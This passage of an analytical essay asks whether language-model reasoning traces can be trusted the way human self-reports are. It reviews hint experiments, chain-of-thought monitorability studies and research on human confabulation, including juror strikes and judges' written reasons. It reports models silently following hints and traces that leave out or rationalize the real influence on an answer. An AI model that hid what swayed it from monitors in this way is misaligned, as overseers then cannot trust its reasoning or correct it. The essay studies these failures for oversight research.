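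Even a perfect record of the manager's conscious thoughts might not mention the sailing line's influence. Ericsson and Simon point out that people can't explain from memory why they behaved differently from another experimental group, because their thinking never included that comparison. Identifying a hidden influence takes the same kind of comparison, and the manager never considered the file without the sailing line.

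This supports part of Alona Fyshe's claim that people's words match their thoughts when they think out loud. The words match fairly well for thoughts people attended to. But an auditor can't use them to rule out influences that people never attended to, so a recording with no mention of sailing would not show that the manager was unbiased.

### How a trace can help cause the answer

A reasoning trace differs from a think-aloud report because the way language models produce text can make the trace necessary for finishing the task.

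A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer below, in what researchers call a forward pass. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. The next pass starts again at the bottom layer, with the new token as part of its input.

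Within a single pass of a Transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Later passes can use intermediate results from earlier passes, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. A result from the top layer can therefore get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down. This is why Korbak and colleagues say that long serial reasoning has to go through the trace.

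Suppose a model has 60 layers. If it answers immediately, it can carry out a chain of at most 60 steps in which each depends on the last. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the longest possible chain is about 60,000 steps, because each token can carry a result back to the first layer, to be processed through all 60 again.

This makes a trace similar to the manager's sheet of sums. A model that writes 315 while working out 17 × 45 can read that number back and use it, as the manager uses a subtotal. Ericsson and Simon note in their 1998 article that many scientists call writing the most effective way to develop their thinking, because they can criticise an idea once it is on the page. They also mention research that used laboratory records to reconstruct how scientists made discoveries. Working notes can therefore be good evidence of how someone reached a result.

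Reasoning traces are better evidence of the method used to reach a decision than of the motive for using it. The manager's sheet would show that the manager compared payrolls, and an auditor could check the arithmetic, but the sheet would not show why the manager did this and ignored formal qualifications, on which Price might have done better.

### What never reaches the page

The trace is only part of the cause of the recommendation, because the model does not have to write down everything it computes. Both CVs remain in its input while it writes, and every pass can draw on them, including the one that produces the name "Ward". The sailing line can therefore affect the recommendation without going through the trace.

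Each pass also involves far more computation than one token can express. Korbak and colleagues accept that the trace may omit some relevant reasoning, including the incriminating part. They add that the architecture does not ensure that people can understand what does appear, but they expect it to be readable because models learn from human text and so tend to use words roughly as people do.

The words in a trace may also affect the answer less than they seem to, even when they are in a position to influence it. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper by William Merrill and colleagues in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. Dots cannot carry a subtotal from one pass to the next, but they let the model do more computation before it answers. The magazine also reports a 2025 study by Weiyan Shi and colleagues of open models solving maths questions, in which 30% to 60% of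 the steps in the traces had minimal effect on the answer.

### Computation and rationalization

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed judging whether a trace is likely to be informative by which of two roles it plays. In rationalization, the model has already settled on an answer and the text justifies it afterwards, so the real reason need not appear. In computation, the model cannot reach the answer in a single pass and has to write out the steps it needs.

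A trace that is pure rationalization is close to a retrospective explanation because the decision came before the text, even though the trace appears above the answer. The confabulation findings are a fair warning about such traces. They apply much less to traces the model uses to work out its answer, which are closer to working notes.

Emmons and colleagues tested the idea with a hint experiment, which adds a cue to a question and checks whether the cue changes the answer and whether the trace mentions it. They gave Google's Gemini models difficult multiple-choice science questions. In one condition, the hint was simple, a wrong answer placed in the data surrounding the question. In another, the hint was complex, and the model had to calculate which answer it pointed to. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They chose the answer a complex hint pointed to only slightly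 more often than they would have without the hint, and when they did follow one, they often worked through it in the trace.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), a forum post by Dhoot, includes an example of a complex hint. The hint numbers the letters of the alphabet from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. The idea is that a model unable to do this in one pass must write some of it down.

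In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment in October on eleven models from six families. For each model, they chose 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint, so that it was unlikely to be guessing if it gave the hinted answer. They measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer without a hint.

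With simple hints, this excess ranged across the eleven models from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, although the researchers tested it with a different kind of complex hint. The excess was 5 points for both Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.5.

A low figure can mean that a model either disclosed the hint or ignored it. Dhoot and colleagues say they cannot tell whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because having to reason about cheating made them less inclined to do it. Their post reports that nearly every model could decode nearly every hint when asked to and allowed a trace, so simple inability seems unlikely. The most informative case is Claude Opus 4.8, which still often followed complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

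The team then tried five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty. They measured how much each model needed a trace by comparing its accuracy at decoding the hint with and without one. This need varied a great deal between models. Most could solve the logic puzzles without a trace, but gpt-oss-120b needed one. Most needed a trace to multiply long numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely did. So even if a developer shows that a task forces one model to write out its reasoning, they cannot assume the same of another model, or of a later one that can do more without writing.

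Models also mentioned many hints that they could have decoded without writing out their reasoning. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, even where models hardly needed the trace. The traces were therefore informative partly because models mentioned hints out of habit, and not only because they needed the trace to decode them. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could lose this habit if developers trained them against a monitor.

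### When the answer settles before the text ends

A reasoning trace can begin as computation and later become performative. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which is on the programme of the machine learning conference ICML, Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems to find the point at which a model settles on its answer.

After each step of a trace, they decoded the model's intermediate layers as if those layers were its final output. If this gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, they counted the model as internally committed to it. They then checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace yet. On average, at 61.9% of steps, the model had either both committed to the answer and written it, or done neither.

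The match depended more on the type of problem than on the model. It was 4% for one model on planning problems and 92% for another on a broad test of knowledge. Of the mismatches the team's detectors flagged, 58.0% were steps written after the internal signal had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers.

Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps" but say that the label describes only the timing. The measurement doesn't show that the steps gave a false reason. A model that finds the answer early and then checks it carefully would score badly, and so would a pupil who sees the answer to a problem and then writes out a correct proof. The 61.9% figure is therefore not the share of a trace that is honest.

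The study shows that a long trace can contain a lot of text that played no part in producing the answer. It also found that the match tended to be lower on tasks where writing a trace improved accuracy more. Even on those tasks, the whole trace may not be working notes, because a model can need the first half of a trace and then write the second half after the answer has settled.

### Needing the trace without naming the influence

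In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (October 2026) found a more serious gap in the argument from necessity. A model may need a trace to do the task but not to take account of what a monitor is looking for.

Their main example is medical diagnosis. The model reads a patient's file, which lists 22 attributes such as age, medication and laboratory values, and chooses among 10 thyroid conditions. The researchers removed one attribute at a time and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without it, sampling at least a thousand traces for each version of the file. The difference is a minimum estimate of the share of correct answers that the attribute influenced.

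To make sure that the trace was necessary, the study included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when forced to answer immediately. This rules out the possibility that the model already had the answer and was justifying it. A second model then read the traces and counted an attribute as disclosed only if the reasoning used it, because models often copy out the whole file before they start reasoning.

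In the main tests, on the small open model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that needed a trace. A file entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. (Thyroxine is a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe.) The traces almost never mentioned either as a factor. These percentages are averages over only the files in which removing the attribute made a difference of more than 8 percentage points, so they do not describe all diagnoses. A second medical dataset showed similar failures for sex and age.

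Doctors may well have the same problem. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians who thought aloud while diagnosing, cautions that they could voice only what they attended to, so automatic steps may be missing. The model, unlike the doctors, needed its text to reach the diagnosis, but the text still left out something that mattered.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that "necessary" is too coarse a category, and replace it with four levels. These are easier to follow in a harder version of the hiring task. Suppose Ward's CV gives payroll figures for fourteen sites, season by season, while Price's gives annual totals in three currencies. The model now has to write out a long calculation to compare them. (In a choice between two people a guess is right half the time, so the researchers' strict test of necessity would not work here. It needs tasks with many possible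 answers.)

- **Level 0:** The model may not need a trace at all. This was the case if it could choose between the original two CVs at a glance.
- **Level 1:** The model needs the trace to reach its answer. It has to do the payroll sums, but they come out level, and the sailing line then tips the choice in a single pass.
- **Level 2:** The influence works through the calculation and cannot be added separately at the end. Because of the sailing line, the model counts Ward's seasonal staff but leaves out Price's.
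- **Level 3:** Taking account of the influence requires a run of consecutive passes devoted mainly to it. The file gives only a club's name and a race result, and the model has to work out that Ward sails, that the directors do too, and that they would favour Ward.

At Level 2, the hiring trace could contain every sum the model needed, without errors. An auditor might notice that it treats seasonal staff inconsistently, but nothing in the trace would connect this to sailing. The trace would be a proper set of working notes but would still omit the influence that matters.

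The diagnosis results appear to reach this level. The researchers took traces written without an attribute, stopped each one where the model had settled on its answer, and put the attribute back into the file without changing the trace. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore had to act earlier, by changing how the model reasoned as it wrote. The patient's sex affected the diagnosis through the traces, but the model did not give it as a reason in them.

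This evidence is limited because the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and because using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is not misconduct. The method also assumes that an attribute with a clear effect on the answer is important enough for a trace to mention. A model could get a perfect score by claiming that every attribute mattered, which would not help a monitor.

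The levels explain why these results are compatible with those of Dhoot and colleagues. A model must decode a complex hint before the hint can affect its answer, whereas a patient's sex or a line about sailing is stated in the file and needs no decoding. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that traces become monitorable at Level 3 when the run of passes is long enough, provided training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning. Even at Level 3, a model could write unrelated words while working something out.

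If they are right, traces will be better evidence of a model's plans than of its preferences. Sabotaging a project while avoiding detection probably takes many dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to require such steps, though they don't expect this of all dangerous actions. A preference for applicants who sail can affect a decision without any such steps. Similarly, people usually know their own plans but often miss what made one option seem better than another.

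A single trace can also resemble more than one kind of human report. In the harder hiring task, the payroll totals are working notes, and an auditor can redo them. A remark such as "wait, are these figures seasonal?" is more like thinking aloud. The closing sentence, which gives Ward's larger payrolls as the deciding factor, may come after the model has already chosen Ward. In that case it is a retrospective explanation, and the auditor should trust it no more than what the manager tells a colleague. All three kinds appear in the same continuous text, and a monitor that reads only the trace cannot find where the model made its decision, because that requires access to the model's internal activity.

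## Whether models mention hidden influences less often than people

The argument from testimony assumes that models report what swayed them at least as often as people do. Published rates for models range from 2% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers counted. The human rates come from quite different experiments, so it isn't clear that the two can be compared.

### How to count influenced answers

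Most of the figures for models come from experiments that add a hint to multiple-choice questions, typically a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Guan and colleagues ask each question many times with the hint and many times without it. Suppose a model picks B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 runs with it. Even if 20 of those 60 runs would have ended in B anyway, the hint must account for the other 40. The share of B answers that the hint influenced is therefore at least

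R = (rate with the hint − rate without it) / rate with the hint = (60% − 20%) / 60% ≈ 67%.

If the hint also turned the model away from B in some runs, it must have led it to choose B in more than 40 others, so the true share is higher.

Nobody can tell which 40 of the 60 runs these were. A perfectly candid model could mention the hint in 40 traces and honestly leave it out of the other 20. The score therefore divides the share of B traces that mention the hint by R, and stops at 1:

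score = min(1, mention rate / R).

If 15 of the 60 traces mention the professor, the mention rate is 25% and the score is 0.25 / 0.67, or about 0.37. The uncorrected 25% may understate how often the model mentions a hint that influenced it, because it treats all 60 answers as influenced. The corrected score errs in the model's favor, because it assumes that every mention came in a run where the hint changed the answer. A high score also becomes far too easy to get when a hint has little effect. If the hint raises B from 30% to 31%, R is about 3%, and two mentions in 60 traces would be enough for the maximum score. Guan and colleagues therefore drop questions on which the hint has little effect.

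Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio relies on the same subtraction, but some studies of models skip it and count every trial that contained a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that eleven models tested in December 2025 mentioned hints in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those trials include the ones in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so there was no influence to mention. GPT-5.2's low rate could mean that it rarely mentions the hints that affect it, or that hints rarely affect it. These figures are not verbalization rates, so they would be a poor basis for comparing models with people.

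### What hint experiments have found

The first well-known result is from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the right answer to every example multiple-choice question had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on later questions when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

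In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder science questions. James Chua and Owain Evans, also in 2025, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, the same company's model without reasoning training. Training a model to reason seems to make it mention hints more often, though still far from always.

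The largest set of results comes from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 498 questions from the same two sources. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the prompt moved the model from its original answer to the hinted wrong one. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which each have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

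The rates also depended on the kind of hint. The table compares Sonnet's verdicts with those of a second grading method, which searched each trace for telltale phrases and passed only those without any to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
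| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from Sonnet's column that models acknowledge rule-breaking hints more readily than social pressure. In the other column, models acknowledge the professor's hint most often. *Unspoken Hints*, another study of hinted questions, also found that models acknowledge flattering or deferential cues but use leaked answers without mentioning them. The evidence does not support a firm ranking of the influences that models leave out.

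Whether a hint helps the model may affect disclosure more than any of the factors above. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Nearly all the rates above are for hints that pointed to wrong answers.

### The trace and the visible answer

Reasoning models produce two texts, the trace and the answer the user sees. In 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer, Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint (*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

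Hint-related words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, had such words in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. At the other extreme, Qwen3.5-27B had them in 99.3% of its traces and 79.9% of its answers.

The evidence doesn't establish that models recognise the hint and then hide it, although *Lie to Me* describes this gap as suppression. The prompt required the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply naming an option leaves out almost everything in the trace, whether or not it is embarrassing. The trace figures may also be too high, because the word search counted "consistent" as a sign of the earlier-conversation hint and "source" as a sign of the data tag, and both words turn up in ordinary reasoning.

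Even so, the gap matters for the comparison with people. A hiring manager who explains a decision to a colleague is addressing an audience, as a model does in its visible answer. If the visible answer is the right counterpart to the manager's explanation, the model's rate of mentioning the influence in these experiments is about 29%. If the trace is the right counterpart, the same word search gives about 88%. Someone could support or reject the premise that models mention hidden influences less often than people just by choosing which text to count.

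None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The nearest figure comes from Dhoot and colleagues, who found an excess of 38 percentage points in how often GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints. This is a share of all hinted questions rather than of influenced answers, so it doesn't give a verbalization rate. But even if the hints had influenced every answer, at least 38% of those answers didn't mention them, so the verbalization rate was at most 62%.

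### The same traces, different graders

It can be hard to decide whether a trace "mentions" a hint. For example, a trace might begin with the fact that a professor favours B, then give only reasons from chemistry for choosing B. A word search would count this as a mention, but a grader who wants the hint given as a reason for the answer might not.

Young, in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), gave the same 10,276 cases to three automatic graders, and the highest and lowest rates were almost 13 percentage points apart. A search for 38 phrase patterns gave a rate of 74.4%, and the two-stage grader in the table above gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7%.

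For the professor hint, the gap was 43 points. The two-stage grader counted 883 traces as acknowledging the hint when Sonnet did not, and Sonnet counted two that the two-stage grader did not. The panel contributed little to this gap, because the phrase patterns alone had already passed 96.8% of the 883 traces. So the graders disagree mainly because the patterns look for a phrase, while Sonnet judges what role the phrase plays.

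The choice of grader also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve with the two-stage grader and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young does not say which grader is right, and the study can't settle it because it had no traces labelled by people.

Models also cite influences that had no effect. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested how well models' explanations matched the facts that affected their answers. On one question, changing the gender and social identity of the people involved had a large effect on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never cited either. Claude declined to answer the question and often gave the people's social identity as its reason. When the researchers removed that information, Claude declined just as often. Nisbett and Wilson's readers made the same mistake about the messy crib. A verbalization rate cannot detect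 this mistake because it counts only cases where the influence was real.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in most of these studies, so it shows how far the method alone can move a result.

| Study | What it counted | DeepSeek-R1's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Mentions in all trials with a hint | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mentions where the hint changed the answer | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | The same, with their own set of cues | 59% |
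| Young | Hint-related words in the visible answer | 72.5% |
| Young | Traces that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted | 74.8% |
| Young | Traces that the two-stage grader accepted | 94.8% |

Counting methods explain only part of the difference between the two studies. Young worded the hints more bluntly than Chen and colleagues did, which may have made models more likely to mention them, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the studies. The table therefore doesn't show how often DeepSeek-R1 mentions what influences its answers, let alone whether people do so more often.

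### Hints that shape a trace without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection, that a low verbalization rate may be weak evidence about faithfulness. They argue that a trace has to leave things out, and that one that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete but still a true account of the steps that led to the answer. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replies to the first version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* by Barez and colleagues (2025).

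The hiring trace would be like this if the sailing line influenced the model by making Ward's payroll experience look stronger. The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a similar case, in which an applicant's gender and ethnicity affect a model's view of a CV without appearing in the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. They first measured how probable the hinted answer was given a question without the hint and the trace the model wrote for it, then made two swaps.

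- **Direct effect:** add the hint to the question but keep the old trace. Any rise in the hinted answer's probability bypasses the written reasoning.
- **Indirect effect:** leave the hint out of the question but insert the trace the model wrote when it had seen the hint. Any rise must come through the written reasoning, since the hint itself is gone.

The analysis included only traces that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. With a data tag that gave the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger.

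This is good evidence that a trace can pass on the influence of a hint it never names, but weaker evidence that the trace describes the reasoning truthfully. Some traces state an answer before the model gives its final one, and a model that simply copied that answer would also show an indirect effect. Even when the written steps affect the answer, they can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The hint acted through the written steps, but someone reading them would still be wrong about where the answer came from.

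Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models will often mention the hint if they get more tries. They generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-following traces would name the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for Google's small Gemma model when *k* was 16. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and more tries made little difference with the other two kinds of hint.

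They take the rise as a sign that the traces that didn't mention the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But repeated sampling alone could produce a rise this large. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The results for the other hints would stay flat if their chance per trace was close to zero. A monitor also has to judge the trace that went with the action, which may well be one that doesn't mention the hint.

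Their grader was also inaccurate. When they checked it by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated some of the tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and got the same pattern, which supports their main claim despite the grader's errors. Their estimate that at least 80% of traces omitted the hint is less reliable.

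In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues answer this objection in one sentence, accepting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but saying that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. Elsewhere they come closer to their critics. They say a trace does not have to report every internal computation, and they describe traces that leave out a shortcut as "lossy, not false". But they still require a trace to disclose every critical cause. A hint that reverses the answer is surely one, so the disagreement is mostly over whether leaving it out should count as unfaithful.

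Barez and colleagues also consider whether this standard is too strict, given how people behave. In an appendix on human reasoning, they cite Nisbett and Wilson and the split-brain patients as parallels to models that rationalise. They add that the human brain has circuits that signal errors and conflicts, which can stop someone from persisting with a bad line of thought. The appendix gives no rates for people, so it can't show whether models do better or worse than people. Their reasons for holding models to a higher standard don't depend on such rates. People's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, people don't normally undergo training that separates what they say from what they think, and researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be wrong with a person. These reasons count against the third premise of the argument from testimony, that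 traces meet the conditions that make human reports useful. They would apply even if models mentioned hidden influences more often than people do.

### What a fair comparison would need

The reported rates for people and models look similar, although comparing them directly is questionable. A quarter of the subjects in the placebo study mentioned the pill, and just under a third of Maier's subjects mentioned the moving cord. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of hints and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%.

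But those percentages are close by accident. A hint in these experiments is usually a written sentence that names an answer, which is much harder to miss than the position of a pair of stockings. People might mention a professor's opinion nearly every time it swayed them, in which case 39% would be low by comparison. Or they might be reluctant to admit that they had copied, and mention it as rarely as the models do. A fair test would give people and models the same questions and cues, including some cues that help, as Maier's did.

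A fair comparison between models and people would also have to collect their reports at the same stage. It would compare models' reasoning traces with people's think-aloud reports, and compare the explanations both give afterwards.

Answers to direct questions should be analysed separately because such questions can prompt false reports. After each trial, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies said yes. Mehta takes this as proof that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed it when asked. When the instructions told models in advance to look out for hints, they mentioned them in every trial that had one, but also in 68.2% of trials that had none. Some of these mentions may have been denials, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint"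 and could have counted a trace that said there weren't any. Nisbett and Wilson's direct question about the word pairs could also have prompted false reports. A comparison therefore needs control groups of people and models who saw no cue, to measure how often each reports one anyway.

The same graders should judge both sets of reports without knowing which came from people. They should record separately whether a report mentions the cue and whether it gives the cue as a reason, because one of Young's results changed by 43 points depending on which was counted. Differences in length would also be a problem, since a longer report has more chances to mention the cue. In Young's study, the typical trace ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another, while people answering an ordinary question in Petitmengin's experiment averaged 208 words.

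Finally, the study would need outside observers, as Nisbett and Bellows's did, to check whether the reports are more accurate than a stranger's guess. The observers would see the question and the cue but not the report, and guess whether the cue would influence the decision. Hint experiments on models generally have no such observers.

No published study appears to meet all of these conditions, or even to give people the standard hints and count how often they mention them. Such a study would not need to be especially large. Distinguishing a mention rate of 25% from one of 39%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 170 cued answers from people and 170 from models. If 60% of people choose the cued answer, the study needs about 280 participants who see the cue, plus a control group who don't. Each person should answer only one question,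 because asking them about influences would make them watch for influences in later questions.

Neither the 25% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor the human studies show whether models mention hidden influences less often than people. Until someone runs a direct comparison, neither side can treat the first premise as established.

### The nearest match: reported weights

People and models have also taken similar tests of how accurately they can report the weight they gave each feature of a choice. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with a method close to the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing homes and films. Adam Morris worked on both studies.

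The team invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o on 50 of each character's choices without showing it the weights. The model then made new choices for each character, and the team used these to estimate the weights it was applying. In separate conversations, they asked it to report those weights.

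The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54. For GPT-4o without the special training, the correlation was only 0.10 when it was asked about the same choices, so common sense about flats could not explain the result. This comparison partly substitutes for a group of outside observers. In a second round of training, the team trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

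Plunkett and colleagues point out that this is close to the best human result, the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for homes. But people reached that figure without any training in how to report, so a better comparison is the test in which GPT-4o chose for new characters using the preferences it already had. Its correlation was 0.46 before the training in reporting and 0.71 after. The 0.46 is lower than any of the human averages, including the 0.57 for films.

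The human figures also average each person's own correlation over nine attributes, while the model's figure pools 500 attributes across 100 kinds of choice. GPT-4o was answering on behalf of fictional characters, and it is now an old model.

More importantly, these are self-reports, not reasoning traces. The researchers named the attributes and asked the model for a number for each, which it gave without writing out a decision. As Plunkett and colleagues say, their experiment tests whether a model can report what influences it when asked, whereas hint experiments test whether it does so unprompted. A model could give accurate weights for ceiling height and floor area on request and still write a trace that mentions neither.

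## How institutions use testimony they cannot take at face value

The second premise of the argument from testimony is that institutions use people's reports productively, even though many of them are incomplete or wrong. Courts are a good place to test this because they rely on testimony constantly, and researchers have run experiments on several kinds of people who give it. Lawyers and judges are poor sources on what influenced their own decisions, but witnesses can be very good at identifying who committed a crime if the police question them properly.

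### Lawyers explaining why they removed a juror

Before a US trial, each side may use peremptory challenges, or strikes, to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. The Supreme Court banned strikes based on race in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) and extended the ban to strikes based on sex in 1994 (Bennett, 2010).

A Batson challenge has three steps. First, a lawyer who suspects discrimination points to facts that suggest it, such as a run of strikes against Black jurors. The lawyer who made the strikes then has to give a reason unrelated to race. Finally, the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. Morrison, in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, notes that the reason offered at the second step doesn't have to be "persuasive, or even plausible". The procedure therefore depends heavily on the judge's ability to recognise a false reason.

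Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested how hard that would be. They asked college students, advanced law students and experienced lawyers to play the prosecutor in a robbery and assault case with a Black defendant and a good deal of DNA evidence. Each participant had one strike left to use on one of two prospective jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was sceptical about statistics. The researchers meant both to be equally unattractive to a prosecutor. Some participants read that the journalist was Black and the sceptic White, while others read the reverse.

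Participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was White. They struck the sceptic 47% of the time when he was Black and 23% when he was White. Race therefore changed the choice of at least 24 participants in every 100. But Morrison reports that 96% gave either the police misconduct or the scepticism about statistics as their most important reason. Even if the other 4% all named race, at most 4 of those 24, about 17%, gave it as their main reason.

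Participants' reasons also changed to suit the choice. In *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology* (2007), Sommers explains that participants worried most about the journalist's knowledge of police corruption when the journalist was Black, but decided that attitudes to science mattered more when the sceptic was Black. Both concerns rested on facts about the jurors and were sensible grounds for a strike, so a judge who heard only one participant's explanation would have had no reason to reject it.

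Some real lawyers are surely lying about why they strike jurors. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who said of strikes that "pretext is the name of the game here", and *Whitewashing the Jury Box* describes training manuals that teach prosecutors to conceal race-based strikes. But Sommers thinks that many people are unaware of how race influences them. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* supports this with experiments on hypothetical college admissions. Participants favoured Black candidates over White ones and gave nonracial reasons, and a second study suggested that those reasons were not simply strategic. Race may also unconsciously change how someone sees the facts. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in the Batson case that a prosecutor's unconscious racism could make a Black juror seem "sullen" or "distant" when a White juror who behaved identically would not.

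Courts have had more success when they compared a lawyer's stated reason for removing a potential juror with the lawyer's other decisions. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors had used strikes to remove ten of the eleven Black people in the jury pool. *It's Still About Race* describes how this comparison exposed the prosecutors, because White people they had not struck had given similar answers. According to Prison Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection*, courts can also consider strike statistics, differences in the questions lawyers asked Black and White people, and a prosecutor's past misuse of strikes.

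The stated reason is still useful here because the court can check it. If a prosecutor claims to have struck a juror for doubting statistics, the court can check whether the prosecutor accepted other jurors with similar doubts. An auditor can test the payroll manager's story about Ward's experience by looking for people the manager hired over more experienced applicants.

This kind of check needs many comparable decisions, and it often fails. The American Statistical Association's *Batson's Blind Spot* analyses real strikes and finds that Black jurors were struck more often than similar White jurors. The gap was largest among jurors who knew the defendant, or whose friends or relatives had faced criminal accusations. Prosecutors can give a race-neutral reason for striking these jurors, but they seem to act on it more often when the juror is Black. Critics cited in *Batson's Appellate Appeal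 and Trial Tribulations* say that a lawyer can conceal intent with a few perfunctory steps. Sommers argues that the best way to detect bias is to examine data from many judgments, but that discrimination law focuses on the single decision in dispute.

### Judges' written reasons

Judges have less obvious motives than trial lawyers for hiding what swayed them, and they have to set out their reasons in writing. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, with fictitious briefs and small changes to the facts. They randomly varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and which of two defendants the judge read about. The defendants differed in legally irrelevant ways that made one more sympathetic.

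The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendants' characteristics. The rate at which judges upheld the original judgment differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

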